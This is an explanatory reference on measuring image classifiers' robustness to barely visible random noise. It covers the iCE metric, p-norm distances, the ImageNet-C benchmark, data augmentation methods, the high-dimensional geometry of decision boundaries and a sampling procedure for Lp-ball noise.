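# Imperceptible random noise as a weakness of image classifiers, and how to measure it

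## Image classifiers, random noise and data augmentation

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Their answers can change even when a person sees no change in the picture. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames of a fox that a person cannot tell apart. A leading classifier of the time gave "fox" a score of 27% in one frame and 63% in the other. A system that reports an object only when its score is above 50% would find the fox in only one of the frames.

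Researchers already knew that someone could fool a network by engineering an invisible change to an image. Zheng and colleagues showed that invisible changes from ordinary compression, resizing and cropping can also fool a network, even when nobody intends it. Random noise is a simpler kind of change, made by adding small random amounts to the image's pixel values.

In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) proposed the imperceptible corruption error (iCE) to measure how much random noise harms a classifier when people can barely see the noise or cannot see it at all. The iCE is the average rise in error under a fixed set of barely visible random corruptions, as a percentage of the error on unaltered pictures. They put it forward as a minimum requirement for vision models because, they argue, a classifier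 should generalise in line with human perception, whether a change comes from an attacker or from chance.

### Pictures as points in space

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs common in this research, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the 1,024 red values come first, then the 1,024 green and the 1,024 blue, each stored as one byte, which holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide the values by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1 and one step on the original scale is about 0.004.

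Such a list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier assigns a class to every point in that space, including the great majority that look like static. The decision boundary is the set of points where the assigned class changes. Adding noise to a picture moves its point a little, and the classifier's answer changes if the point lands on the other side of the boundary. How often noise changes the answer depends on how close the boundary is and in which directions it lies.

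Image classifiers get some images wrong even without added noise. A classifier's clean error is the share of unaltered test images, not seen in training, that it gets wrong. A network that Siedel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way has a clean error of 5.37%, or 537 of the 10,000 test images.

To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it. The usual choice is a p-norm distance, which combines the differences between two pictures $x$ and $x'$ over all $d$ of their values:

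$$\|x - x'\|_p = \left( |x_1 - x'_1|^p + |x_2 - x'_2|^p + \dots + |x_d - x'_d|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Take a grey picture of three pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and a noisy copy with values (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The pixels differ by 0.03, 0 and 0.04. The distance between the pictures depends on p:

| Distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | (√0.03 + √0.04)² | 0.139 |
| L1 | 0.03 + 0.04 | 0.07 |
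| L2 | √(0.03² + 0.04²) | 0.05 |
| L-infinity | the largest single difference | 0.04 |

As p grows, the largest difference has more influence on the Lp distance, and L-infinity depends only on that difference. L0 counts how many values have changed, which here is two out of three.

The formula does not give a norm when p is below 1, because making two changes separately can then add up to a shorter distance than making both at once. In the example, changing only the first pixel gives an L0.5 distance of 0.03, and then changing the third adds 0.04, for a total of 0.07. Changing both at once gives a distance of 0.139. Siedel and colleagues use these distances while acknowledging that calling them norms is an abuse of the term.

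The size limit on a change is called epsilon, and it can only be interpreted if p is also known. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture shifts by 0.01, that one faint change has an L-infinity distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of about 0.55, an L1 distance of about 31 and an L0.5 distance of about 94,000. Research on deliberate attacks has a few conventional limits for CIFAR pictures, including 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. All of these distances give a change in a smooth sky the same weight as an equal change in rough grass, where a person would be less likely to notice it, so none of them models human vision.

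### Chance and search

A random corruption is a change drawn from a stated distribution without regard to the classifier. The L-infinity version adds a separate number, drawn uniformly between minus epsilon and plus epsilon, to each of the picture's 3,072 values. An adversarial perturbation can be just as small, but an attacker searches for one that makes the classifier fail. A typical attack works out whether raising or lowering each value pushes the classifier towards a mistake, then changes all the values slightly in the harmful direction at once. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives an example in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical.

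Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the difference down formally. For a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ with true class $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, robustness to corruption is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[ P(f(c(x)) = y) \right]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every change $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

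$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

A successful adversarial attack proves that at least one misclassified point lies near the image. Testing with random corruptions helps show how common such points are. Siedel and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial robustness and robustness to random corruptions did not necessarily bring each other, and in which adversarial robustness was much harder to achieve in high-dimensional spaces.

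Nobody searched for the difference between the fox frames or drew it from a stated distribution, so the frames fit neither description neatly. Cropping and resizing leave traces that follow the edges of objects, while noise of the kind in iCE does not depend on what the picture shows.

### The benchmark for visible corruptions

Most research on random damage to pictures has studied damage that people can see. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a database with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 15 types of corruption in four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Most imitate effects that occur in real cameras. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured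 dots. Each type comes at five strengths, which makes 75 altered versions of every picture. Researchers may train on other distortions but not on these, because the test measures how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on.

The strengths range from "negligible to pulverizing", according to an appendix to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. *SwordBench* (2026), a later evaluation that reuses the corruptions, leaves out the top strength because it often hides the object completely. Errors on visible corruptions are therefore hard to interpret. If fog covers a dog, a wrong answer is partly due to the picture, and a person might fail too. Noise that nobody can see doesn't make the dog harder for a person to recognize, so an error caused by that noise is a failure of the classifier.

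The score for the benchmark is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption type $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five strengths $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean. AlexNet gets 88.6% of pictures wrong under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five strengths. ResNet-50, a later and better network, has a corruption error of 80% on that type, so it gets about 71% of the noisy pictures wrong, compared with 23.9% of clean ones.

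Siedel and colleagues calculate mCE differently. They drop AlexNet and take the plain average of the error rates over 19 corruptions and five strengths, 95 numbers in all:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{19 \times 5} \sum_{s=1}^{5} \sum_{c=1}^{19} E_{s,c}$$

The four additional corruptions are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied them as a separate set for tuning, so some papers count 15 corruptions in the benchmark and others count 19.

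The two versions of mCE can give nearly the same figure for quite different performance. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, which means it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet and gets about 61% of the pictures wrong. One of the networks in Siedel's experiments has an mCE of 76.46% on a smaller dataset, where the figure means that the network gets 76% of the corrupted pictures wrong.

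ImageNet-C was still in use in 2026. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mCE on it and on two successors, one with ten new corruptions and one with twelve that imitate three-dimensional effects. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the score to models that handle both text and images, with 49 corruption types. But large models now train on images from across the web, which already contain blur and compression artefacts. According to *LAION-C* (2025), scores are saturating, and it is unclear whether the models have become more robust or have simply seen the test distortions in training. This is less of a concern for networks trained on one small, fixed dataset, as Siedel's are.

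### Three small datasets

Siedel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size but much finer classes, so a network must distinguish otters from beavers and maples from oaks, with only 500 training pictures per class. Tiny ImageNet also has 500 per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*, but it has 200 classes, and its pictures are twice as wide and twice as high. The last column of the table gives the clean error of a DenseNet, one of the study's three network designs, after standard training.

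| Dataset | Classes | Size in pixels | Numbers per picture | Training pictures | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 5.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 23.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 100,000 | 37.38% |

### Four ways of altering the training pictures

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images, so that the classifier learns to ignore the alterations. For example, a picture of a cat rotated by a few degrees keeps the label "cat". Mirroring and random cropping are routine, and Siedel's standard training includes both. Four stronger methods are relevant to what follows.

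*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) picks N transformations at random for each picture from a set of 14, such as rotating, shearing, shifting, and changing the contrast or brightness. It applies them one after another, all at the same strength M. The user finds good values of N and M by trying a few.

*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed even those two settings. It applies one random transformation to each picture and picks the strength at random each time from a scale of 0 to 30.

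AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) is more elaborate. It sends a picture through three separate chains of one to three random operations, blends the three results in random proportions, and then blends that mixture with the original. This gives variety without changing the picture too much. Training adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the original and two such mixtures disagree.

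Mixup combines two different training pictures, and their labels along with them. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j$$

With λ at 0.7, a picture of a cat overlaid with a picture of a dog is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. This is meant to make the network's output change gradually from one training picture to another.

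None of the four methods adds random noise to individual pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out of AugMix every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, so that the benchmark would still test classifiers on corruptions they had not seen in training. Adding such noise to the training images is a separate technique, called noise training, and it can reduce performance. When Zheng and colleagues trained an image-ranking network on pictures with Gaussian noise, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 5,065 at 0.2. Siedel and colleagues tested the four methods with and without noise training.

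## Theory: why faint random noise should rarely change an answer

Faint random noise rarely moves an image across the decision boundary, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions and very little of it points towards the boundary. For most images, imperceptible noise should therefore leave the answer unchanged, even where an attack of the same size, aimed entirely at the boundary, would succeed. The mathematics is simplest for linear classifiers, and neural networks often behave much like them over short distances.

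### The square root of the dimension

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each of an image's $d$ values by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

The decision boundary is the set of images for which the total is zero. It is flat, like a plane in three dimensions, and the shortest path to it runs along the weight vector $w$. Moving the image at right angles to $w$ does not change the total.

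Suppose the boundary lies at an L2 distance $r$ from the image. An attacker who moves the image straight along $w$ needs a change of length $r$. Noise of length $s$ has no preferred direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, $s^2$ is the sum of the squared movements along $d$ perpendicular directions. Chance favours none of them, so each has an average share of $s^2/d$. The typical movement along $w$ is then $s/\sqrt{d}$, which reaches the boundary only when

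$$s \approx \sqrt{d}\, r$$

$\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR picture, which has 3,072 values, and about 390 for a 224×224 colour picture, a common size for networks trained on ImageNet.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers with two classes. They bounded how long the noise can be before more than a chosen share of noisy copies changes class. For a share of 1%, that length is between $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary. In their toy example, a classifier that distinguished vertical from horizontal lines in 2,500-pixel images tolerated random noise at least 15 times as long as the smallest successful attack.

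Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to many classes and to boundaries that curve gently. They draw one direction at random and measure how far an image must move along it, forwards or backwards, before the answer changes. With high probability, this distance is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance to the boundary. The constants are loose because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary, in which case the image must move much further.

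### Mixing chance with search

The 2016 paper also covers noise that is partly random and partly adversarial. Pick $m$ directions at random, and let an attacker use whatever combination of them does the most harm. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the attacker then needs a change of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r$$

As before, the attacker can use only the part of $w$ that lies in the $m$ directions, which accounts for about $m/d$ of its squared length. When $m$ is 1, the change is purely random noise, and when $m$ is $d$, it is an ordinary attack. Searching 1% of the dimensions, about 31 directions for a CIFAR picture, reduces the required change from about 55 times the length of the smallest attack to ten times.

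Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. They divided the length of the smallest successful change by the length the formula predicts, so a perfect prediction would give 1. When $m$ was 1% of $d$, the averages for the four networks ranged from 1.04 to 1.10. This is good agreement, but they tabulated no smaller share. For purely random noise, they show one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that a network relabelled "artichoke" only once the noise was plainly visible.

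### Noise of other shapes

The argument so far measures noise by its L2 length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out the ratio between random noise and the smallest attack for every p from 1 to infinity, measuring both by the same p-norm. For a linear classifier, the ratio is of the order of

$$d^{1/p}\, \frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p'} = 1$$

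At p = 2 the ratio is exactly $\sqrt{d}$. For other values of p it depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the image. If $w$ points in a typical random direction, the ratio stays close to $\sqrt{d}$ for all p above 1 and is somewhat larger at p = 1. The result does not extend to the L0.5 noise that Siedel and colleagues also use.

The protection disappears if a classifier's answer depends on only one of the picture's 3,072 values. The problem then has one dimension in practice, and L-infinity noise can change that value by up to epsilon, which is also the most an attacker could change it.

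*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a related reason why the exact type of noise matters so little. The movement along $w$ is a weighted sum of thousands of small independent amounts. By the central limit theorem, this sum approximately follows a bell curve regardless of how each amount is distributed, as long as a few of them don't dominate the sum.

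Franceschi and colleagues tested their estimate on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, with 200 photographs. They looked for the noise size at which 1.5% of noisy copies changed class. They had fitted the estimate's one constant to a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and with the same constant it closely predicted VGG-19's behaviour for every p they tried. They also treated colour rounding as a kind of L-infinity noise. As the estimate predicted, most photographs kept their label even after rounding to 3 bits, which visibly distorts a picture.

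### From error rates to distances

If we know how often noise of a given strength changes a classifier's answer, we can use the same geometry to calculate how near the boundary must be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Ford and colleagues use Gaussian noise, which adds to each value in the image a separate random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. In $d$ dimensions, nearly all such noise has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the noisy copies lie close to a sphere around the original image. They assume that the correct label is the same for every copy. If the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is flat, the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane, and the error rate is the share of the sphere's surface that the plane cuts off.

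In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies very near its equator. A plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must therefore pass close to the centre, where the original image is. The movement towards the boundary follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, so an error rate $\mu$ gives the distance exactly:

$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and for 1% it gives −2.33.

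In their example, a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at $\sigma$ = 0.1. The nearest error is then about 0.23 from the original picture. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, so an error at that distance would be unremarkable. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR picture, the noise has a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than the typical noisy copy is.

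Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some were trained normally, some with noise, and one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial examples. For each test image, they found the noise strength that produced errors 1% of the time. They then ran an attack to find the nearest error and compared its distance with the one the formula predicted.

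Most of the results lay close to the line for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network was the furthest from that line, because its boundaries were further from the images than its error rate in noise implied. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the distance to the boundary and the amount of noise the networks tolerated, but noise training increased tolerance more and adversarial training increased distance more.

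The formula and the attack agree less closely on single images. The plotted points are medians over groups of 50 images, and the attack finds a nearby error that may not be the nearest. For one ImageNet photograph, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the boundary, and the attack found an error at 0.189. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the formula predicted 0.081, and the attack found an error at 0.159. The formula predicts the scale of the distance well, but it can be wrong by a factor of about two.

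### How close an image must lie

The following estimate is this reference's own calculation. It applies the formula to noise with an L2 length of 0.5, one of the corruptions that Siedel and colleagues include in iCE for CIFAR pictures. Such noise moves an image along any one direction by about

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.009$$

For the noise to change the answer 1% of the time, a flat boundary must be about 2.33 × 0.009 = 0.021 away. Other probabilities give other distances:

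| Chance that the noise changes the answer | Distance from the image to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.021 |
| 0.1% | 0.028 |
| 1 in a million | 0.043 |

These distances are tiny. An attacker with the same budget of 0.5 could cross a boundary 24 times as far away. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, a change of length 0.021 alters each by about 0.0004, a tenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. An image that is at all likely to change class under such faint noise lies almost on the boundary.

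The chance also falls off very steeply. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $s$ crosses a flat boundary at distance $r$ with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{s^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

For $s$ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.05, this is less than one in ten million. If we tested a few thousand noisy copies of such an image, the classifier's answer would almost certainly never change, although an attacker could fool it with a perturbation one tenth as long as the noise.

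The number of errors under faint noise therefore depends mostly on how many test images lie very close to the boundary. With one flat boundary, noise can change the answer for at most half of the noisy copies of any image, and for fewer than 1% of the copies of an image more than 0.021 from the boundary. For this noise to raise a classifier's error rate by three percentage points, at least 4 in every 100 test images would have to lie within 0.021 of the boundary.

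Part of the argument holds even if the boundary is not flat. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which shows that, for a given error rate in noise, the median noisy copy is furthest from an error when the errors fill a half-space (one side of a flat boundary). So if Gaussian noise of this strength causes errors 1% of the time, half of the noisy copies lie within 0.021 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The theorem does not guarantee this for the original image.

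### Where the boundary bends

The square-root result still holds if the boundary curves slightly. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary without crossing it, at the point where the boundary bends most. For purely random noise, their proof requires this radius to be at least $5d$ times the image's distance from the boundary, which is more than 15,000 times that distance for a CIFAR image. The radius must be this large because noise long enough to reach the boundary moves the image about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far sideways as towards the boundary, and over that sideways distance even a slight bend can substantially change how far away the boundary is.

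Curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. The boundaries were nearly straight, except where those of different classes met.

Fainter noise moves an image less far along the boundary, so the boundary can curve more sharply before the noise crosses it often. If an image were 0.021 from a flat boundary, noise of length 0.5 would cross it 1% of the time. If the boundary instead curved around the image like the inside of a sphere, by simple geometry the noise would cross it more often than not when the sphere's radius was below about 6. If the boundary curved away from the image, crossing would be rarer than with a flat boundary.

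Han and colleagues found direct evidence that the flat approximation works best for faint noise. They extended the half-space formula to many classes, counting each noisy copy only once even if it crossed several boundaries. They then compared the formula with the results of 10,000 noisy copies per image for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The formula was more accurate when the noise was fainter.

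An experiment by Sutton and colleagues fits the flat model less well. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each image. Where the attack worked, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times the attack's length. With changes of up to twice the length, at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for only 0.17% of the test images. That share rose to 2.57% at up to five times the length and 40.57% at up to ten times.

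These results support the claim that random noise is much weaker than an attack. But if the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the attack would change at most about 1 image in 5,000, far fewer than the 40.57% observed. This is perhaps because the attacks were not the shortest possible. If the true distance to the boundary was half of what the attack found, a flat boundary would produce even more changes than observed. Boundaries that bend towards the images could have the same effect.

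Mathematically, a classifier need not have gently curved boundaries. *PixelDefend* (2017) gives an example of a deliberately bad classifier, built from a network that is 92.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 87.3% accurate when random noise changes pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A second program estimates how probable each picture is, and it gives noisy pictures very low probabilities. The combined classifier uses the network's answer for probable pictures and a random label for the rest. It is about 90.6% accurate on clean pictures and 11.0% on noisy ones, where random guessing would give 10%. Since the data also permit a classifier like this, the usual robustness of networks to noise must come from the kind of solution they tend to learn.

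Real training can produce exceptions too. Ford and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit network that adversarial training had made resistant to small attacks. It was 78.2% accurate under strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found that this network first applies a threshold that pushes each pixel towards black or white, which makes the network far from linear.

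### How many images lie that close

Geometry gives the width of the layer in which faint noise matters, but the number of images in that layer depends on the network and the pictures. Ford and colleagues found at least one image about this close to an error, a photograph of a panda. The network misclassified a point only 0.024 away from it as an "indri", a kind of lemur.

They also measured how errors in stronger noise are distributed over the CIFAR-10 test set. They used a network trained and tested on noise with $\sigma$ = 0.1, about eleven times as long as the faint noise in the example above. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. The half-space formula places those images within about 0.31 of the boundary. Vulnerability to noise is therefore not confined to a few unusual images, but this result doesn't show how many test images lie within 0.02 of the boundary.

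Higher resolution does not guarantee that random noise will rarely change the answer. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ grows with resolution, but it multiplies the distance to the boundary, which may shrink. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical images get closer to the boundary as the dimension rises. The classifier's extra robustness to random noise, compared with an attack, then disappears, and noise has a fixed chance of changing the answer however many dimensions there are.

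Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied how resolution affects attacks on real images. They shrank high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of values but not the content. Attacks needed less distortion as the resolution rose. Some theorists hold that high-dimensional geometry makes this unavoidable, but their proofs assume that image classes are much less tightly clustered than real ones turned out to be. The study leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

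Han and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 pictures most vulnerable to noise tend to have neutral colours and an object that resembles its background, while the most robust pictures are bright, with an object that stands out. A small network could tell the two groups apart from the pictures alone with 92% accuracy. The classifier they studied was also much more robust to noise on pictures of frogs than on pictures of airplanes.

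## How the imperceptible corruption error is defined and computed

Computing a classifier's iCE takes seven error rates on the same test images. One is the clean error, $E_{\text{clean}}$. The other six, $E_1$ to $E_6$, are the error rates under six kinds of faint random noise. The iCE is the average rise in error divided by the clean error:

$$\mathrm{iCE} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(E_i - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{n \cdot E_{\text{clean}}}$$

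Here $n = 6$ is the number of corruptions. Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 5.0% and gets 5.2%, 5.9%, 5.5%, 5.6%, 5.8% and 5.0% of the images wrong under the six kinds of noise. The increases add up to 3.0 percentage points, and dividing by 6 × 5.0 gives an iCE of 10%, which means the noise adds, on average, one mistake for every ten the classifier already made.

Siedel and colleagues print the formula without the brackets around $E_i - E_{\text{clean}}$. Someone who takes it literally might subtract the clean error once instead of six times. The classifier in the example would then score 93.3%, and one unaffected by the noise would score 83.3% instead of zero. The published results include many values close to zero, so they only make sense with the brackets.

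An iCE of zero means that the classifier makes as many mistakes with the noise as without it, on average over the six corruptions, and a negative value means that it makes fewer. One CIFAR-100 network, which Siedel and colleagues trained on images with L0.5 noise, has an iCE of −1.0% and a clean error of 25.86%, so it makes about 26 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images with faint noise than without it. This may be because faintly noisy test images resemble its training images more than clean ones do, but a difference this small could also be chance.

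The lowest possible iCE is −100%, for a classifier that makes no mistakes under noise. The highest depends on the clean error. The standard CIFAR-10 network has a clean error of 5.37%, so its iCE would be 1,576% if noise reduced it to guessing among ten classes. The standard Tiny ImageNet network has a clean error of 37.38%, so its iCE would be only 166% if noise reduced it to guessing among 200 classes.

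### The six corruptions

Each corruption draws its noise at random from all changes up to a size epsilon, measured by one of the p-norm distances. Siedel and colleagues use the same settings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and mostly larger ones for Tiny ImageNet:

| Distance | Epsilon for CIFAR | Epsilon for Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | 25,000 | 700,000 |
| L1 | 25 | 125 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 2 |
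| L10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| L50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| L-infinity | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The set has no L0 noise, which pushes a small share of the values to their extremes and leaves the rest alone.

Siedel and colleagues chose the distances and epsilons by looking at a small sample of images with the noise at full strength. They did not measure what other people could see, so "imperceptible" in the measure's name reflects only their own judgement. An earlier version of the paper, *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Vock and Morozov, 2023), described the selection as "highly experimental, subjective and probably not generalisable" to other datasets, image sizes or observers.

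### Drawing the noise

L-infinity noise is easy to sample because each value can be drawn separately. Sampling is harder for the other distances because the limit applies to all the values together.

Mathematicians call the set of all changes up to size epsilon a ball, whatever its shape. In three dimensions, the L2 ball is round, the L1 ball is an octahedron and the L-infinity ball is a cube. Sampling the L2 ball by drawing points from the cube around it and discarding those outside the ball is impractical for images. Only about one point in 40 million would be usable in 20 dimensions, and a CIFAR picture has 3,072 dimensions.

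Siedel and colleagues adapted a method from control engineering. Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo (1998), in *Uniform Sample Generation in ℓp Balls for Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, wanted to test control systems whose properties are uncertain within known bounds, and showed how to draw samples evenly from such a ball. For an image with $d$ values and any finite $p$ above zero, the procedure is:

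1. For each of the $d$ values, draw a random number from a gamma distribution with shape $1/p$ and scale 1, and raise it to the power $1/p$.
2. Give each number a plus or minus sign at random. Call the resulting list $x$.
3. Calculate the p-norm of the list, $n = (\sum |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and divide every number by it. The list now has a p-norm of exactly 1, so it lies on the surface of a ball of size 1.
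4. Draw a number $w$ evenly between 0 and 1, and set $r = w^{1/d}$. This decides how far from the centre the sample lies.
5. Multiply the list by $\epsilon r$ and add it to the image.

The grey picture of three pixels from earlier has values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and in this example the L2 noise has an epsilon of 0.05. If the first two steps give (0.3, −1.2, 0.4), the L2 norm of this list is 1.3, and dividing by it gives (0.231, −0.923, 0.308). If $w$ is 0.512, its cube root $r$ is 0.8, and epsilon times $r$ is 0.04. Multiplying the divided list by 0.04 gives the noise, (0.009, −0.037, 0.012). The noisy picture is (0.509, 0.163, 0.812), which is an L2 distance of 0.04 from the original.

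The procedure works because of the distribution in the first step. Together with the random sign, it gives each number $t$ a probability density proportional to $e^{-|t|^p}$. For p = 2 this is a bell curve, and for p = 1 it is a two-sided exponential, known as the Laplace distribution. The density of the whole list is the product of these terms:

$$e^{-|t_1|^p} \times \dots \times e^{-|t_d|^p} = e^{-\|t\|_p^p}$$

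The probability density of the list depends only on its p-norm, so all lists with the same norm are equally likely. Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005), in *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓₚⁿ-ball*, build on an earlier theorem that the list divided by its norm is statistically independent of the norm. They also show that adding one exponentially distributed random number to the sum $\sum |x_i|^p$ before taking the root in the third step spreads the result evenly through the ball, so no separate radius is needed.

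The earlier version of the paper described a first step that draws the numbers from a Laplace distribution for every p, which is correct only for p = 1. Noise for different distances would then have differed in strength but hardly in character. The published version corrects the distribution and lowers the CIFAR epsilons for three of the six corruptions: L0.5 from 50,000 to 25,000, L10 from 0.06 to 0.03 and L50 from 0.05 to 0.02.

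### Almost every sample has the full strength

The fourth step hardly matters for pictures. If we shrink a $d$-dimensional ball to a fraction $r$ of its size, its volume shrinks to $r^d$ of what it was. In three dimensions, an eighth of the volume lies in the inner half. In 3,072 dimensions, the share of the volume within 99% of the radius is

$$0.99^{3072} \approx 4 \times 10^{-14}$$

About 95% of the samples lie in the outermost thousandth of the ball's radius, and the median sample is at 99.98% of the full radius. In practice, noise "up to" epsilon is therefore almost always close to epsilon in size. This means the iCE measures how a classifier behaves at six particular noise strengths and gives no information about fainter noise. It also means the full-strength images that Siedel and colleagues inspected are representative of the test images.

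*A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007), a work on control systems, calls this concentration the surface effect and offsets it by drawing the direction and size of the disturbance independently. The same could be done here by replacing $r = w^{1/d}$ with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of the samples would then have less than half the full strength.

### The same noise in L2 terms

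Nearly all the samples lie at the surface, so the noise for each distance also has an almost constant L2 length. This length gives a common scale for comparing epsilon values as different as 25,000 and 0.01.

The average of $|x_i|^p$ in the procedure is $1/p$, so the norm $n$ is close to $(d/p)^{1/p}$. The average of $x_i^2$ is $\Gamma(3/p)/\Gamma(1/p)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The L2 length of the noise is then approximately

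$$\epsilon \left(\frac{p}{d}\right)^{1/p} \sqrt{d\, \frac{\Gamma(3/p)}{\Gamma(1/p)}}$$

For L-infinity noise, it is $\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The following figures are this reference's own calculations. A grey level is one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The typical change is the square root of the average squared change to a value.

| Corruption | L2 length, CIFAR | Typical change, CIFAR (grey levels) | Largest change in a picture, CIFAR (grey levels) | Typical change, Tiny ImageNet (grey levels) |
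|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | 0.40 | 1.8 | about 20 | 3.2 |
| L1 | 0.64 | 2.9 | about 17 | 3.7 |
| L2 | 0.50 | 2.3 | about 8 | 4.6 |
| L10 | 0.53 | 2.4 | about 5 | 4.2 |
| L50 | 0.58 | 2.7 | about 5 | 5.2 |
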